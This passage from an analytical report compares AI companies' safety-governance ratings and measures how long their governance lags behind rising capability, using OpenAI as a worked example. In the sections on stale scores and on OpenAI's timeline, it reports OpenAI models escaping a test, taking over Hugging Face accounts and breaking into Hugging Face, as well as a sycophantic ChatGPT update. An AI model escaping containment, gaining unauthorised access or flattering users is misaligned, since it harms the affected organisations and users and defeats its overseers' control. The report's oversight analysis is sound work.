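| Lowest overall score | Mistral, 0.33 | Cohere, 8 percent |

Each of the institute's reviewers gave a company one grade for a whole area, though not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six results. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that one gave an A and another an F.

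One SaferAI researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores. A company gets 0 percent if its framework doesn't mention a practice and 100 percent if it describes an exemplary one. A firm promise scores higher than a sentence beginning "we may consider". SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can challenge any score they think is wrong.

The two ratings have five companies in common. They agree about who is at the top but not about the rest:

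| Company | Institute: overall | Institute: governance and accountability | Institute: safety frameworks | SaferAI: risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B- | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C | 12% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 16% |

Google DeepMind is third in the institute's index but last of these five in SaferAI's governance scores. SaferAI considers only a company's framework, and Google DeepMind's refers vaguely to an "appropriate governance function". The institute's reviewers could also consider the company's other documents and its survey answers. By contrast, SaferAI gave xAI's framework 75 percent for encouraging staff to speak up, while the institute gave the company an F for governance and accountability.

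That F is mostly about whistleblowing, because three of the four indicators in the institute's governance area concern it and the fourth covers the company's legal structure. Risk governance, including who owns each risk and who oversees decisions, is one of four indicators under safety frameworks. If reviewers weighted every indicator in an area equally, legal structure and risk governance together would make up about 8 percent of a company's overall grade (2 × ¼ × ⅙). An assessor who wants to know whether anyone can stop a launch should therefore read the reviewers' comments rather than rely on the overall grade.

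SaferAI's governance scores are more relevant to that question. The overall median was low, at 20 percent. The median for having an executive risk officer was 0 percent, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0 percent for internal audit. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75 percent. Most of these practices therefore exist somewhere in the industry, so companies can't easily argue that nobody knows how to do better.

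Companies with less at stake arguably sometimes make the best promises. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. A company can more easily promise an annual external audit when none of its models is likely to fail it. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and second for governance.

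### What the ratings leave out

Both ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. SaferAI gave xAI credit for promising in its framework to share test results, though it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's test results and limits. The institute considers incidents as well as promises, but it can't verify companies' claims and assumes that official reports are truthful.

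The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which included the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. The institute's July 2026 index, based on evidence collected up to June 3, put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad range of tests. That same month, OpenAI's models escaped from one of those tests and broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers weren't necessarily wrong, since a company can run many good tests and still fail to contain the models it is testing. But a reader who took the grade as a sign that OpenAI's testing was safe would have been misled.

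Neither rating adjusts for impact. The institute asked its reviewers to apply the same expectations to companies of every size. This makes the grades comparable, but a company with 800 million weekly users and a C could easily be a more urgent problem than one with a thousand weekly users and a D.

Comparing each part of a company's governance with the minimum maturity level for the company's impact rating shows where the governance falls short. This is more sensible than dividing each score by the company's impact, since a company with ten times as many users doesn't need ten times as many auditors.

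### Why an average can hide a missing brake

Suppose an assessor scores five parts of a company's governance on the maturity scale, adding a 0 for any part that doesn't exist. The company has good tests, good channels for staff warnings and reasonable audits. Only the chief executive can halt a release.

| Element | Score | Shortfall at low impact (minimum 2) | Shortfall at medium impact (minimum 3) | Shortfall at high impact (minimum 4) |
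|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channels for staff warnings | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal audit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| External audit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent power to halt a release | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The company's average score is 2.8, which is comfortably above the minimum for low impact and close to the minimum for medium impact. But its lowest score, 0, describes the company better, because if the chief executive wants to launch a dangerous model, the launch will go ahead even though tests will reveal the danger, staff will report it and auditors will confirm it.

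Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the assessor gives triple weight to the power to halt a release, the average is still 2.0 (14 ÷ 7), the minimum for low impact.

The same thing happens with real scores. SaferAI divides risk governance into six parts, and oversight by the board and similar bodies counts for 20 percent of the total. G42 scored 38 percent for governance and OpenAI 35 percent, but G42 got 0 percent for oversight and OpenAI got 45 percent. Ranking companies by their weakest part would put OpenAI well ahead of G42, because OpenAI's lowest score was 20 percent, for risk culture. Doubling the weight of oversight would also put OpenAI ahead, with about 37 percent to G42's 32 percent. Giving all six parts equal weight would instead increase G42's lead, to about 43 percent against 37. Anthropic stays first under all of these rules.

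Companies' rankings in the institute's index also depend on the rule. Anthropic's overall score is clearly higher than OpenAI's, but the two companies tie if they are ranked by their weakest area. Both got a D+ in that area, existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling much more capable AI.

Judging a company only by its weakest element also has problems. The more elements an assessor scores, the more likely one of them will be zero. All of the 12 companies SaferAI rated scored 0 percent on at least one of its 20 governance criteria, so this rule would give them all the same result. A single mistaken score can also decide the verdict. And a zero may reflect only a gap in the documents. Meta, for example, got 0 percent for board oversight although a board committee oversees major risks.

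An assessor can avoid most of these problems by applying the rule only to essential elements. For a frontier developer, these should include an independent power to halt a release, a reliable way for test results to reach whoever holds that power, and control over models during tests. The assessor should record missing information as unknown instead of zero, then ask the company about it. If the company still won't answer, a low score is fair. The average is still worth reporting beside the score for the weakest essential element, because it shows how much other work remains.

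### Have the scores improved as the models have?

A single score can't show whether governance is keeping pace. For that, an assessor needs at least two scores from different dates. SaferAI used the same criteria for earlier scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, so the two sets make a rough comparison possible:

| Company | Governance score, July 2025 | Latest score | Did the company revise its framework in between? |
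|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% | 49% | No |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 12% | Yes |
| Meta | 15% | 15% | No |
| xAI | 23% | 16% | Yes |

OpenAI's score fell by three points although its framework had not changed. The raters must have read the same text differently. The differences were larger on individual criteria. OpenAI's score for using external auditors, for example, fell from 75 to 50 percent. An assessor should therefore ignore small changes in the total scores.

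The declines at Google DeepMind and xAI are partly real. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that would review its decisions, and the new one names none, so its score for having a committee to advise management fell from 90 to 10 percent. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its promises. Google DeepMind may still have its councils, since a company can simplify a document without changing what its staff do, but outsiders can no longer check whether the right council met.

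The institute's grades also show little improvement. It rated eight companies in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, and marked only Meta as improving and four as declining. Capabilities rose quickly over the same period. The ratings predate the reforms that followed the Hugging Face breach, so they can't show whether those reforms helped.

### Measuring the governance lag

The governance lag is the time between a rise in a company's impact and the arrival of a process fit for it. It is easier to interpret than a change in a score, because an assessor can calculate how much the company's models improved in the meantime:

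growth during the lag = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, about 3.3 doublings (12 ÷ 3.6), or a tenfold increase, occur between a company's annual governance reviews. About 1.1 doublings occur in the four months between the signing of the Joint Commitment and its January 31 deadline.

These calculations use capability as a stand-in for impact, but the two can diverge. Lewis points out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate would be transformative. Similarly, the first model that can break into a hospital's network, even if it usually fails, may raise the danger more than the next two doublings.

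The lag also depends on which dates the assessor chooses. The start should be the earliest date the company could reasonably have known about the danger, because starting from the first public harm rewards a company for not looking for dangers. The end should be the date the new process began to work. Companies tend to publish the announcement date, which may be months earlier.

### A worked example: OpenAI from April 2025 to December 2026

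OpenAI is the best company to try this on because investigators, journalists and the company itself have published so many dates. The last column uses the 3.6-month doubling time throughout, although growth may have been slower in 2025.

| Rise in impact | Governance change | Lag | Growth in time horizons during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach:** a sycophantic update goes out to ChatGPT, which has 500 million weekly users (April 25, 2025) | OpenAI promises to let personality problems block a launch (early May 2025) | About a week | Less than 1.1 times |
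| **Reach:** ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users (October 2025) | Deadline for meeting extra EU duties (January 2027) | About 15 months | 18 times |
| **Hazard:** models take over two Hugging Face accounts (May 13, 2026) | OpenAI starts monitoring all of Astra's tool use (August 7, 2026) | 86 days | 1.7 times |
| **Realized harm:** models break into Hugging Face (July 11, 2026) | OpenAI sets up a system for tracking and publishing misbehavior (September 2026) | About two months | 1.5 times |
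| **Realized harm:** the same breach | Deadline for hiring an external auditor (December 31, 2026) | 173 days, if OpenAI is on time | 3 times |
| **Realized harm:** the same breach, after two employees had warned executives | No publicly known rule for what happens when staff say that tests are moving too fast | 147 days by December 5, and still growing | 2.5 times |
| **Hazard:** OpenAI can't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra (August 6, 2026) | Stronger protections in place when Astra launches (September 2026) | None for the public | None |

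OpenAI did best in the last row, where it recognized a danger and added protections before customers could use the model. It also reacted quickly to the sycophantic update, although it only made a promise that week. The lag for that row should end when OpenAI had a working test for sycophancy, but that date isn't public.

The lag for monitoring is the most open to dispute. OpenAI took 27 days counted from the July breach, or 86 days counted from May 13. The true lag is probably even longer, because the two employees complained about monitoring months before the breach. An assessor should ask OpenAI for the date of the employees' first e-mail and count from then.

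Apart from the lack of an auditor, the longest gap that OpenAI could have closed on its own concerns warnings like theirs. OpenAI may have changed its internal rules without announcing it. If so, it could fill this gap in the table by providing the rule and its date.

Regulators are responsible for most of the 15-month delay before the EU duties apply. But OpenAI could have adopted similar controls earlier, and its users were exposed in the meantime regardless of who was responsible. The 18-fold growth in that row is a poor guide because it measures the length of tasks a model can do, while the duties concern a service with many users.

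### Does the verdict survive other measures?

Time horizons grow faster than most other measures of impact, so an assessor who uses only them will tend to find that companies' governance is falling behind. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. METR's figures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but one could still come. The table repeats three of the calculations with measures that grow more slowly.

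| Measure | Growth in a year | Growth in the four months to the January deadline | Growth in OpenAI's 86 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, doubling every 3.6 months | 10 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Time horizons, at the older rate of 7 months | 3.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing, tripling every year | 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, at the rate from April to October 2025 | 2.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

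A yearly review looks too slow on every row. Even the number of users, the slowest measure here, would more than double between reviews. Whether a shorter lag is acceptable depends much more on the measure. Four months is a long time when a company's models are quickly getting better at hacking, but it may be acceptable for a process that deals with the number of chatbot users. An assessor should therefore match the measure to the danger, using capability when the danger is hacking or sabotage, and the number of users when it is chatbots responding badly to people in distress.

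None of these measures includes severity. If ChatGPT's users doubled while a better model halved the rate of harmful responses, the number of people harmed might stay the same, and the company's existing process might still be adequate. A company could reasonably defend a slow response on these grounds, but it would need to publish the rate of harmful responses before and after the growth, measured the same way.

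### What would count as keeping pace

An assessor should set the standard before looking at the company's dates, or it will be tempting to set one that the company happens to meet. A reasonable standard has four conditions:

- Every essential element reaches the minimum level for the company's impact.
- When the company can foresee a dangerous ability, it has working controls before it gives a model with that ability access to tools.
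- When a danger surprises the company, it has a working process within one doubling of the measure that fits the danger.
- The same failure doesn't happen again afterward.

The limit of one doubling is a judgment call. If a company takes longer, it will be applying its new process to models with time horizons at least twice as long as those of the models that showed the need for it. The limit also gets shorter as progress speeds up. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a company had seven months to respond to a surprise, and now it has less than four.

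OpenAI's record on the third condition is mixed. Its system for publishing misbehavior arrived within one doubling of the breach. Its monitoring also met that limit if the count starts on May 13, but would miss it if the employees sent their first e-mail before about April 19. The external auditor will arrive after about 1.6 doublings even if OpenAI meets its deadline, and by December 5 OpenAI had already gone 1.3 doublings without a rule on staff warnings. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, the auditor would be on time, and OpenAI would have until February 2027 to deal with staff warnings. The EU duties come too late at either rate, and also when measured against the growth in ChatGPT's users.

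OpenAI failed the second condition regardless of the doubling time. Two employees had told executives about the weak monitoring, so OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, yet its models had access to tools before the controls were working. To show that it now meets this condition, OpenAI could publish two dates for its next model with a new hacking ability. The date when the controls for that ability passed an independent check would have to be earlier than the date when the model first got access to tools.
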